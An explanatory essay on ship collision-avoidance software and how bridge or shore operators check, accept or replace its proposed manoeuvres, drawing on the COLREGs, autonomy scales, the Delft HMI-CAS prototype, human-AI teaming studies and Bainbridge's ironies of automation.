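# Human–machine cooperation in ship collision avoidance: how operators check, accept and replace a system's proposed manoeuvre

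## Ship encounters, the collision rules and who makes the decision

A ship collision-avoidance system is software that predicts encounters with other ships and proposes, or carries out, a manoeuvre to stay clear of them. Some of these systems, such as a prototype from Delft University of Technology, show the operator their proposed manoeuvre and mark the manoeuvres that would lead to a collision. The operator, who works on the ship's bridge or in a control room ashore, is responsible for the decision and can accept the proposal or enter a different manoeuvre, which the software then checks. The operator and the software can therefore catch each other's mistakes, but this helps only if operators accept good proposals, reject bad ones and replace those they reject with better manoeuvres.

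In an invented encounter in open water and clear weather, the own ship (the one under the operator's control) is heading north at 12 knots. A target ship, which the own ship must keep clear of, is about 6 nautical miles away, 42 degrees to the right of the bow, and heading west at the same speed. If neither ship changes course or speed, the target ship will cross half a mile ahead, and the two will be closest about 21 minutes from now, roughly a third of a mile apart. That is too close for large ships in open water. The system proposes a turn of 50 degrees to port (left), but the officer of the watch would turn 40 degrees to starboard (right).

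Ignoring the time a ship takes to turn, the port turn keeps the ships at least 2.2 miles apart and the starboard turn at least 2.4. Distance alone does not settle the choice, so the officer has to find out why the software proposes port. The software may have detected a fishing boat or a shoal to starboard that the officer has missed, or it may have the target ship's course wrong or have applied the wrong rule to the encounter. It has no data on what the officer has just heard over the radio, or on the yacht that is visible from the window but too small for the radar. It also cannot check the starboard turn until somebody enters it. Even with the same facts, the officer and the software may reach different conclusions about what the rules require.

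### How an officer judges the risk

The oldest test for collision risk needs only a compass. If the bearing of an approaching ship (its direction from the bridge) stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships are on course to collide. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), a US government edition of the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, gives this test in Rule 7. Risk exists if the bearing "does not appreciably change", and may exist even when it does, for instance at close range or near a very large ship. In the invented encounter, the bearing shifts by only 3 degrees in the first ten minutes, while the distance falls from 6 miles to 3.2. An officer who looked only twice could easily miss the shift.

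Instruments add to what the crew can see and hear. Radar measures the distance and bearing of any object that returns an echo, and a series of echoes gives the object's course and speed. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Large ships on international voyages must transmit this data, as *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) points out, but a small boat may send nothing. The electronic chart shows depths, hazards and the planned route. Rule 5 still requires a lookout by sight and hearing as well as by all other suitable means, and Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on "scanty information", especially scanty radar information.

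From these data the radar computes two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if they continue as predicted, and the time to it is how long the officer has until then. Let r be the target ship's position relative to the own ship, and v its velocity relative to the own ship. Then

time to CPA: t = −(r · v) / |v|²

distance at CPA: d = |r + t v|

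Here the target ship starts 4 miles east and 4.5 miles north of the own ship, so r = (4, 4.5). It moves west at 12 knots while the own ship moves north at 12 knots, so v = (−12, −12). The first formula gives 102/288 of an hour, or 21 minutes, and the second gives 0.35 miles. A negative time would mean the ships had already passed their closest point.

Both formulas hold only while both ships keep their course and speed, and Porathe notes that the other ship's intentions may be unknown. A ferry about to turn for its berth can have a safe CPA on the screen until it turns. Porathe quotes a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, which advises trying for a CPA of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. Both turns in the example meet this guideline, but the present course does not. The CPA does not determine which ship should move, or which way.

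### What the COLREGs require

For ships in sight of one another, the COLREGs sort most two-ship encounters into three kinds. Rule 13 covers overtaking. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side), where only the other's stern light would be visible at night. The overtaking ship must keep clear until it is "finally past and clear", and a ship in doubt must assume that it is overtaking. Rule 14 covers two power-driven ships that meet head-on or nearly so. Each must turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side, and a ship in doubt must also assume that this rule applies. Rule 15 covers crossing. The ship with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, "if the circumstances of the case admit", avoid crossing ahead of the other.

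Rules 16 and 17 set out what the two roles involve. The give-way ship, the one that must keep clear, has to take "early and substantial action". The stand-on ship must at first hold its course and speed, so that the other has something steady to steer around. Its duty changes as the range closes:

- It must hold on while the give-way ship still has time to act.
- It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action.
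- It must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision.

In a crossing, a power-driven stand-on ship that uses its permission to manoeuvre in the middle stage should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on its port side. The other ship should be turning to starboard to pass behind it, and the two turns would bring the ships together.

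In the invented encounter, the own ship has the target ship to starboard, so it must give way. The officer's turn takes it behind the target ship. The system's turn, to port, takes it 2.4 miles ahead of the target ship's bow, and the ships reach their closest point after 41 minutes instead of 15. Rule 15 does not ban a port turn, and circumstances can override its advice against crossing ahead. But the port turn needs a justification, and the officer is right to refuse it if the system cannot show one, such as a shoal or a third ship.

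Other seafarers also expect a turn to starboard. Porathe traces the habit to 1840, when Trinity House in London drew up a rule that steamships on crossing courses should alter to starboard and pass port to port. In fog, the ships' duties change, but the preferred direction stays mostly the same. Rule 19 applies when ships are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility. No ship is then the stand-on ship, and one that detects another by radar alone should, so far as possible, avoid turning to port for a ship forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship.

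Two more rules apply in all these cases. Rule 8 requires action that is positive, made "in ample time" and large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other ship by eye or radar. A string of small alterations should be avoided because the other ship may not notice them. The action must result in a safe passing distance, and the crew must keep checking until the other ship is past and clear. A ship that needs more time to assess the situation must slow down or stop. Rule 2 holds ship and crew answerable for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", or good seamanship. It also allows them to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Porathe remarks that after an accident there is a good chance that somebody has broken one half of Rule 2 or the other.

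#### The words that call for judgement

The COLREGs use the terms "early", "substantial", "ample time", "safe distance", "apparent" and "so close" without defining them in miles, minutes or degrees. Officers interpret these terms using their training and the situation, but a programmer must choose numbers, and those numbers determine how the ship behaves. For example, a system programmed to treat 3 miles as early will still be holding its course when a cautious officer would already have turned.

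Porathe argues against writing numbers into the COLREGs because the text would become very long and still miss cases, whereas general wording stays valid as ships and training change. Porathe would put the numbers in the algorithms instead. Developers could derive them from large collections of AIS tracks by measuring how much room navigators in a given area keep around their ships. This seems sensible, but tracks can also record habits that depart from the rules. In one of Porathe's examples, an officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn said that they kept out of the way of everything that moved because they were so fast and manoeuvrable. Software that learned from those tracks would give way where Rule 17 requires it to stand on, which would match local practice but surprise anyone who expected it to follow the written rule.

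Traffic makes the judgement harder because the rules on crossing and overtaking deal with ships in pairs. In a busy strait, a turn that clears one ship can create a close encounter with the next. It can also be unclear which rule applies. Porathe notes that fog lies in banks, so the own ship may be in clear air while the target ship is hidden. Rule 19 then applies, and there is no stand-on ship. Two competent navigators can therefore read the same screen and choose differently, so a disagreement between an officer and a system is only weak evidence that either has made an error.

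### Ways of sharing the decision

How much such a disagreement matters depends on who acts if nobody settles it. With the least automation, the equipment only sounds an alarm when a predicted CPA falls below a set limit, and the officer does everything else. The ship classification society DNV distinguishes four further modes in *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. In decision support, the system is a kind of "co-pilot" that analyses information and gives advice, which the operator may follow or ignore. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for acknowledgement, but a person receives its planned actions in real time and can stop or override it. Under full autonomy, a person steps in only in exceptional circumstances. Under remote control, people carry out the operation from outside the ship.

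The step from advice to supervised autonomy is the big one because doing nothing then allows the proposed manoeuvre instead of preventing it. If the officer in the example is busy and does not respond, own ship carries on north towards a pass at a third of a mile under an advisory system, but turns to port under a supervised one.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses a different scale. It concerns maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which IMO defined as ships that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of autonomy:

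- **Degree one:** a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers are on board to operate it. Some operations may at times run unsupervised, with the crew ready to take control.
- **Degree two:** a ship that people control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- **Degree three:** a ship that people control from another location, with no seafarers on board.
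- **Degree four:** a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The two scales line up only roughly.

| Way of sharing control | Who chooses the manoeuvre | If the operator does nothing | IMO degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | Operator | Ship keeps its course | One |
| Advice | Operator, with a proposal on the screen | Ship keeps its course | One, with the operator on board |
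| Automatic action under supervision | System, unless the operator stops it | Ship carries out the system's manoeuvre | One, with a crew ready on board; unclear if the only supervisor is ashore |
| Remote steering | Operator ashore | Depends on the ship's fallback arrangements | Two with seafarers on board, three without |
| No supervision | System | Ship carries out the system's manoeuvre | Four |

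The degrees fit poorly because the first three mostly record where the people are, not who decides. Degree three covers both a person ashore who steers every turn and one who only watches software do it. IMO drew up the degrees for a review of its own treaties, to find out which provisions would obstruct autonomous ships. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, guidance from the marine insurer West P&I, stresses that the degrees are not mandatory and that IMO did not intend them for classifying conventional ships in service.

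A single label per ship also misleads because the division of work between people and the system can change within a voyage. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, give the example of a ship that crosses open sea with little human intervention and then needs close human oversight as it nears port. DNV's class notations, the labels that certify a ship's equipment, allow for this. One ship can have decision support for navigation on part of a voyage, supervised autonomy on another part, and remote control of its machinery throughout. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, wants the industry to drop the degrees altogether, since the MASS Code, the non-mandatory safety code that IMO adopted in 2026, deals with functions and modes of operation instead. The Code's approach is better for collision avoidance, and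 the degrees remain useful mainly because so much of the research literature refers to them.

### Situation awareness and transparency

An operator needs an accurate picture of the traffic, usually called situation awareness, to judge a proposed manoeuvre. Situation awareness has three levels. At level 1, the operator perceives what is around the ship, such as a target ship on the starboard bow, steaming west. At level 2, the operator understands what this means, in this case that the ships are crossing and the own ship must give way. At level 3, the operator projects what will happen next, for example that the ships will pass a third of a mile apart in 21 minutes, or more than 2 miles apart after a turn to either side. Song and colleagues define the term similarly and apply it to software as well as to seafarers. A failure at one level causes errors at the levels above it, so an officer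 who has not noticed the fishing boat to starboard will misjudge the starboard turn even if they know the rules well.

Transparency means showing the operator what the system has detected, what it plans to do and why. In the example, a transparent display would show which ships the software is tracking, that it has classed the encounter as a crossing, where the port turn leads, and what counted against a turn to starboard. The officer could then see at once whether the software had chosen port because of a shoal or by mistake.

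Porathe uses the word with a different audience in mind, the people on nearby ships, who also need to understand what an autonomous ship is doing. Software that tracks traffic at very long range might detect a conflict hours before a human navigator would, and turn the ship for reasons nobody else can see. Porathe's remedies include a purple masthead light for ships in autonomous mode, a broadcast of the intended route, and software that behaves in a humanlike way. However, a system that manoeuvres only as people expect may have to pass over a manoeuvre that it calculates to be better.

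## The argument for combining human and machine judgement

The Delft prototype is designed to ignore the COLREGs when it chooses a manoeuvre. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance*, left the rules to the operator because programming software to interpret them was still too hard. In their simulated two-ship encounter, the own ship heads north at 10 knots and must give way to a ship heading southwest. The software proposes a turn to port, much as in the invented encounter. When the operator enters a starboard turn instead, the software follows it. The simulation shows that the software can accept a correction, but the paper reports no tests of whether navigators would make one.

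The design rests on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines compute many possible trajectories faster and more reliably than people do.
2. People interpret the rules and good seamanship better than machines do.
3. A system that joins the two therefore does better than either alone.

Huang and colleagues call combining human and machine judgement a "win-win" solution. In their account, earlier systems left either the officer or the machine to find a safe manoeuvre alone. An alarm system detects the danger, and the officer must then work out how to avoid it. An automatic system finds a manoeuvre, but an officer who dislikes it can only switch to manual control, analyse the encounter again from the start and hope that enough time remains.

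Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because it also depends on how well the operator tells good proposals from bad ones.

### Fast machines and late officers

Machines can evaluate manoeuvres faster than officers can. In the largest encounter simulated in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026), four ships had 164,934 possible combinations of manoeuvres. The program could evaluate all of them, which no officer could do on watch.

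Huang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Graziano and colleagues, which found that in many accidents the operators took evasive action too late or not at all. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) cites estimates that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions, and an analysis of 513 collisions that found breaches of the rules were the largest factor.

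These figures are weaker evidence about machines than they seem. People were in charge of nearly all the ships in such studies, so most errors were bound to be human. Accident records also leave out the encounters that officers resolved, including those in which they made up for faulty equipment. Porathe (2023) points out in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that taking people off the ship removes both a source of error and a source of "human ingenious recovery", and that nobody can assume the gain outweighs the loss.

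Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. In Porathe's reconstruction, based on an interim accident report and press coverage, low oil in the diesel generators triggered an automatic shutdown to protect them. The safety function worked as designed, but it could not take into account that the ship was close to a rocky shore, and the engineers had no chance to postpone it. At the worst point the ship was about one ship's length from grounding.

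The reliability of a collision-avoidance system is also limited by its data and settings. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, notes that methods which predict ships' movements depend on accurate estimates of where the ships are, how they handle and what the surrounding traffic will do. A computer doesn't tire, but if its data give the wrong course for the target ship, it will get the wrong answer every time it repeats the calculation. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, varied a few input parameters of one avoidance algorithm and got different manoeuvres. It concluded that autonomous ships' movements might be hard to predict from other ships.

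### How well software applies the COLREGs

Planners, the programs that choose the manoeuvre, now handle the simplest encounters well. Programmers translate rules into formulas that software can check. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), for example, the rule for a give-way ship defines "early" action by two time limits. Once an encounter persists, the ship must carry out the required manoeuvre within a set number of seconds and remove the collision risk within twice that time.

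*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) tested a planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, each with one other ship. The planner followed the traffic rules in 96% of them when steering a container ship and in 92% when steering a tanker. About 3% to 4% of the scenarios ended in a collision, and these happened when the other ship did not react as the rules require. Rule 17 covers this case by requiring a stand-on ship to act when the give-way ship fails to.

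Many test sets would not reveal the weakness. In *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms*, Lee, Namgung and Kim (2025) point out that scenarios written from the rules assume every ship obeys them. They built scenarios from 19 real collisions in Korean waters, seven of them in port. The scenarios include changes of speed, strong currents and encounters where nobody can strictly apply the rules.

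Programmers also have to set exact boundaries where the COLREGs are vague, and they choose different ones. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which describes software that monitors rule compliance in real time, counts a ship as head-on if it approaches within 10 degrees of the bow. Lee and colleagues use 11.25 degrees. A ship coming the other way 11 degrees to starboard is therefore crossing by the first definition and head-on by the second. The own ship must keep clear in both cases, but the target ship should hold its course if it is crossing and turn to starboard if it is head-on.

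Crowded water is harder still, because the rules deal with ships in pairs. Lercher and colleagues simulated three ships on converging courses, each of which had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other but could not do both. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above following the encounter rules, but they do not rank the duty to give way against the duty to stand on. The program selected a solution in which all three ships turned to starboard and broke their stand-on duties.

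The program found collision-free solutions in all seven encounters that the researchers tried, with up to four ships. When a ship broke a rule, the program could show that keeping it would have meant doing worse on a duty that the law ranks above that rule or does not rank relative to it. This is real progress because an operator or an investigator could check the reason. But the simulated ships met in good visibility, chose their whole trajectories before the encounter began and agreed on them by exchanging messages. An officer on an ordinary ship cannot take part in that exchange.

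Only part of good seamanship can be expressed in numbers. In *COLREG and MASS*, Chang, Wijeratne and colleagues (2024) cite figures from a standard guide to the rules, such as that a stand-on ship in an open-sea crossing should not let the give-way ship come within about twelve times the stand-on ship's length, or 1.3 nautical miles for a 200-metre ship. They think programmers could catalogue such practices. But when they compared 32 papers from 2018 to 2022 with the 53 functions they counted in an ordinary avoidance process, they found that the research results were inconsistent with normal navigation.

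Other developers try to model their systems on human seamanship. *Learning human collision avoidance behavior for autonomous ships* describes a planner trained on the behaviour of navigators in a bridge simulator. According to the trade publication Marine Link, Rolls-Royce's project leader said that the company's system was "indistinguishable from good seafarer behavior" and that instructors had assessed it exactly as they would assess a person. Such an assessment is the right kind of test for the premise that people interpret the rules better, but a developer's statement about its own product is weak evidence without the scores and the list of encounters.

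Some hazards depend on what an object means. A flag on a buoy may show that there are divers in the water, but a planner that works from positions and speeds treats the buoy like any other obstacle. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, AI models that interpret images and text together, could handle such hazards. They used 40 harbour scenes showing fires, diver flags, people overboard or warning signs. Each model had to describe the hazard and choose a cautious path from a numbered set, and at least 11 people rated the options.

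The best models scored 0.87 out of 1 for describing the hazard and a safe response. Choosing a path was harder, and the best model picked one that the raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard. The margins of error overlap because there were only 40 scenes. The models had the most trouble with diver flags, which they often missed or mistook for ordinary buoys. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

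Language models can also reason about the rules in words. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes one that gets traffic data from other programs and then recommends a manoeuvre under the COLREGs. The paper demonstrates it in simulated head-on encounters, where the rule is simplest.

In November 2026, *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* listed interpreting the COLREGs and putting them into algorithms among the continuing challenges. The premise that people apply the rules better than software is therefore plausible for crowded water, ships that break the rules and hazards that have to be interpreted. It is doubtful for two ships in clear weather, where the software mostly complies with the rules and tired or distracted officers break rules they understand. Huang and colleagues say that a simple added rule could have stopped their software from proposing the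 port turn.

### When a pair does better than its members

A short formula shows what else the argument needs. Let e be the share of encounters in which the system proposes a wrong manoeuvre, meaning one that is unsafe or breaks the rules without good reason. Let c be the share of wrong proposals that the operator catches and replaces with good ones, and f the share of good proposals that the operator replaces with wrong ones. Then

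error rate of the pair = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The operator and system together do better than the system alone only if ec > (1 − e)f, where e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of those that the operator catches, and f is the share of good proposals that the operator spoils. If 5% of proposals are wrong and the operator catches 60% of them, the operator helps only if they spoil less than about 3.2% of the good ones. If only 1% of proposals are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.6%. As the system improves, an operator who catches the same share of errors must therefore spoil a smaller share of good proposals to avoid making the results worse.

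The Delft prototype lowers f in one way, by raising an alarm if the operator enters a manoeuvre that leads to a collision. It does not warn about a manoeuvre that is safe on the map but breaks the rules.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the condition is often not met. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

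When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The difference probably arises because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

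A later medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), fits this pattern. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only conventional references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

If ships follow the same pattern, an officer should improve the results of a planner that ignores the rules, because the officer is a much better judge of them, but might worsen the results in simple encounters that a planner already handles well. The right comparison also depends on whether the ship needs an officer anyway. If it does, the system only has to improve on the officer working alone, and the meta-analysis suggests it can. If the ship could sail by itself, keeping a person in charge is justified only if the person and the system together do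 better than the system alone.

Defenders of combining human and machine judgement can reply that few of these experiments divided a task into parts. Nearly all showed people the AI's answer and let them make the final decision. Huang and colleagues want to give the geometry to the machine and the rules to the person, which should suit each better. This reply is only partly fair, because their operator also sees a finished proposal and has to decide whether to overrule it.

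### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a deeper objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, and then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and both tasks are hard for somebody who rarely acts.

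Skill fades without practice, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may be less able than one who steers every day. Navigators fear this loss. The operator also lacks a current picture of the situation and needs time to build one. The cases that reach the operator are those too difficult for the machine, so they call for more skill than usual. Watching is also hard, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

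Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person cannot check the decision by working through it again. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator of a collision-avoidance system, for example, can see that a port turn breaks with custom, but cannot recalculate the paths of six ships to find out whether the turn is necessary.

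In the formula, an operator's c probably falls as e falls, because an operator who has accepted hundreds of good proposals has had little practice at rejecting bad ones. The Delft design is exposed to this problem because its automatic mode is a form of supervised autonomy. Huang and colleagues say the operator should monitor the system constantly, but an operator who has stopped paying attention approves the port turn without knowing it.

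In their review of work on people and autonomous ships, Song and colleagues report that operators often need longer than expected to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite first results from automated inland vessels, where operators could need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. At sea, that delay is short if the alarm comes ten minutes before the closest point of approach, but long if the other ship turns unexpectedly at close range.

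As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impossible. Porathe would schedule remote operators at different levels of readiness, so that the software can allow for the time a person needs to respond. An alarm screen would show the conflict, the planned manoeuvre and the time left before the ship carries it out. Porathe also doubts that remote operators will keep the skill to steer by hand, and suggests that they set a course and speed instead.

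The Delft operator already works this way, so losing steering skill matters less. But working this way does not protect the skill the argument relies on most, judging what the rules require in a difficult encounter. To practise that regularly, operators would probably have to decide what to do in some ordinary encounters before seeing the system's proposal. This practice would take time on every watch, and Porathe's ideas come from a concept paper, so both need testing.

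### What would settle the question

A fair experiment would give the same encounters to the system alone, to navigators alone and to navigators with the system, and would include a known share of wrong proposals. The main test of the argument would be whether navigators with the system made fewer errors than either the system or navigators alone. If they rejected good and bad proposals at the same rate, their rejections would not help to separate the two, and any benefit would have to come from the manoeuvres they entered instead. The experimenters would need to score those manoeuvres separately, because an officer can be right to reject a turn to port and still hit a fishing boat by turning to starboard.

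Results for each type of encounter matter as much as the average. If combining human and machine judgement helped in three-ship encounters but not in simple crossings, that would support calling on the operator only when duties conflict. The premise that operators interpret the rules better than a planner would fail if experienced assessors, without knowing who had steered, rated a planner as highly as good navigators in crowded water with ships that broke the rules. Superior judgement would then no longer be a reason to keep an operator, though other reasons, such as legal responsibility, might remain.

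Testing Bainbridge's objection requires longer trials, in which each group of operators sees wrong proposals at a different rate. If operators catch errors as dependably when one proposal in a hundred is wrong as when one in five is, and still do so after months of service, the objection is much weaker. If they catch a smaller share when errors are rare, each improvement in the planner makes the operator's check less dependable, and a test with frequent errors will overstate how well operator and planner perform together at sea.

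## What a system must display before its manoeuvre can be checked or replaced

An officer can correct a bad proposal only if the system gives them enough information to judge it. If the screen in the invented encounter shows only a turn of 50 degrees to port, the officer can either accept the turn or take manual control and work out the encounter from the start. To replace the turn, they also need to know which other manoeuvres are safe. Huang and colleagues classified the outputs of collision-avoidance systems by what each lets an operator do.

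### Five outputs and six actions

The classification uses the manoeuvre space, a plane in which each point is one choice of course and speed. The simplest output is a single point, and the fullest marks every part of the plane that leads to a collision. The operator can take manual control whatever the system displays, but the other five actions depend on the display.

| Output | What the operator can do, apart from taking manual control |
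|---|---|
| One safe manoeuvre | Accept it |
| The best manoeuvre by a cost function | Accept it, or change the cost function |
| A finite list of safe manoeuvres | Pick one from the list |
| A region of safe manoeuvres | Choose freely within the region |
| All the dangerous regions | Choose freely outside them, or ask the software to check any alternative |

A cost function is the formula by which the software ranks manoeuvres, for example by how far each departs from the present course and speed. An operator who dislikes the result could increase the penalty for port turns and rerun the software, but this is an indirect way to request a starboard turn. Systems can also combine outputs, as the Delft prototype does by showing the best manoeuvre together with all the dangerous regions.

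Suppose that the officer in the invented encounter would rather slow down than turn. Ignoring the time the ship takes to lose speed, slowing from 12 knots to 6.5 would keep the ships just over 2 miles apart. A list of three safe turns does not show whether slowing down is safe, because the software may have rejected that option or never considered it. A safe region that covers only starboard turns does not show this either. But if the display marks every dangerous manoeuvre, the officer can check whether the new speed falls inside a marked region.

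The map is useful here because it is complete. A display of all the safe manoeuvres would work just as well, since any other manoeuvre would be dangerous, but the fourth output shows only one safe region and there may be others.

Software can also check a single alternative by simulating it, without drawing a map. Radars on large ships already have a trial-manoeuvre function, which predicts the effect of a course or speed that the officer enters. A system with a simpler display could therefore still check an alternative on request, although only the last of the five outputs is enough by itself to check any alternative. The map mainly makes it easier to find a good alternative. Huang (2019), in *Supporting Human-Machine Interaction in Ship Collision Avoidance Systems*, the doctoral thesis behind the prototype, points out that officers who work from the closest point of approach may have to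 try several manoeuvres before they find a safe one.

### Why most planners lack a complete map

Huang and colleagues compared 14 planning methods and credited only one, the velocity obstacle, with all five outputs. It works out every course and speed that would lead to a collision and then chooses one outside that set. Most of the others can find an answer without classifying the alternatives:

- **Rule-based planners** apply coded rules to arrive at a course, a speed or a procedure, such as increasing the rudder angle until the way is clear. Some do not check for collisions thoroughly enough to guarantee that even this one answer is safe.
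- **Potential-field planners** treat the destination as a force that attracts the ship and obstacles as forces that repel it. The sum of the forces gives one course.
- **Model-predictive planners** search for the series of future commands with the lowest cost. They produce a best trajectory, but a flat map of course and speed has no room for every possible series of commands.
- **Replanning methods** draw a new path around the places where other ships are likely to be, and return that path.
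- **Discrete planners** test a limited set of courses and speeds. Two of them, called the dynamic window and the decision disc, earned full credit for a list of safe manoeuvres but only partial credit for regions, because they leave gaps between the points they test.

The comparison rests on published descriptions of the methods, and some of its entries are open to dispute. For example, Huang and colleagues did not credit a discrete planner that Johansen and colleagues published in 2016 with being able to offer a list of alternative manoeuvres. The planner tries fixed changes of course and speed and keeps the one with the lowest value on its cost function. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display on the same planner and took alternatives from the candidates it had scored, such as the lowest-cost turn to port or the lowest-cost reduction in speed.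 The planner can therefore supply a list, although a designer would still have to remove the unsafe candidates.

The distinction between the velocity obstacle and the decision disc is also doubtful. Huang proves that the simplest velocity-obstacle method, which assumes that the target ship keeps its course and speed, gives the same result as the Collision Threat Parameters Area, a method from the early 1980s. Yet the comparison puts the older method in the decision-disc group, with partial credit. Part of the reason given is that decision discs assume a constant course and speed, but the simplest velocity obstacle does too.

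Gaps between the tested points are also a weak objection if the points are close enough together, since officers usually order courses in whole degrees. Almost any software that can predict the ships' movements could produce a usable map by testing one course and speed after another. The comparison is a fair guide to which outputs researchers had chosen by 2020, but it makes the complete map look harder to produce than it is.

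### From detection to execution

The Delft prototype is called HMI-CAS (Human-Machine Interaction oriented Collision Avoidance System). Its navigation system gathers data on the own ship and the traffic, its guidance system chooses the manoeuvre, and its control system operates the propeller and rudder. Huang and colleagues placed the operator's interface inside the guidance system, so the operator can change the decision and leave the steering to the software.

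The guidance system also contains a global planner, which sets waypoints towards the destination, and a local planner, which finds a way around other ships. An encounter then goes through seven steps:

1. **Detection.** The local planner predicts where the ships will go and checks whether the present course and speed would bring the own ship within the safety distance of another.
2. **Map.** The interface draws the manoeuvre space, with changes of heading from left to right and changes of speed from bottom to top. Red regions mark the dangerous set. If the present setting lies in one, the ship needs to act.
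3. **Proposed manoeuvre.** A red asterisk marks the software's choice. If the course to the next waypoint is safe, the software takes it. Otherwise it keeps the present setting if that is safe, and if not, it looks for a small change. The cost function gives changes of speed a weight of 81 and changes of heading a weight of 1, because navigators usually prefer to turn.
4. **Operator's entry.** An operator who disagrees selects another point, for instance on a touch screen.
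5. **Safety check.** The software compares the point with the dangerous set.
6. **Alarm.** If the point lies in a red region, an alarm reminds the operator that the manoeuvre is unsafe.
7. **Execution.** The control system steers to the chosen heading and speed, and the cycle starts again with new data.

In the invented encounter, with a safety distance of 2 miles, the red region at 12 knots would stretch from about 46 degrees port to 32 degrees starboard of the present course. The proposed port turn and the officer's starboard turn both lie just outside it, on opposite sides. The starboard edge is nearer to the present course, so software designed to favour small turns should have proposed starboard. The officer can look for a second red region on that side, which a fishing boat might cause. If there is none, the map does not explain the port turn, and the officer has good reason to distrust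 the proposal.

Small details in how the map is drawn affect whether an operator can read it. In an early design, the centre stood for the heading the software had last ordered, which a ship still turning might not have reached. An operator could then pick a point to the right of centre and the ship would keep turning to port. Huang moved the centre to the ship's actual heading and speed, so a point to the left of centre always means a turn to port.

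An operator's correction does not always last. In the Delft simulations, the ship kept to the operator's starboard turn because the port turn was no longer the smallest change. But the software heads for the next waypoint as soon as it calculates that this is safe. In a simulated crossing with model-sized ships in Huang's thesis, the ship turned back ten seconds after a turn to starboard, while the target ship was still on the line to the waypoint. The operator can postpone the return by choosing the centre of the map, but must be watching when the software proposes it.

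The operator can also use the map to find a manoeuvre that the software has missed. To speed up its search, the automatic mode uses a simplified version of the safe area, which leaves out some safe manoeuvres. In an extreme case, it may find no solution even though the operator can still see a blank area on the full map.

### If the operator does nothing

The prototype carries out its proposed manoeuvre unless the operator intervenes, whether or not the operator has authorised it. Huang distinguishes this arrangement, in which a person supervises the machine, from one in which the machine needs a person's authorisation. Jose and colleagues chose the second arrangement for their display, so the supervisor must either approve the manoeuvre or take over the ship. A system that requires authorisation is closer to what DNV calls decision support.

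Whether it is safer to execute a manoeuvre automatically or wait for consent depends on what the ship ought to be doing. If the own ship must give way and the danger is real, automatic execution protects an operator who has fallen asleep, while a system that waits for consent lets the own ship continue towards the other ship. If the danger is false, perhaps because the software has misjudged the target ship's course, waiting does no harm, but an automatic turn may create a conflict with a third ship.

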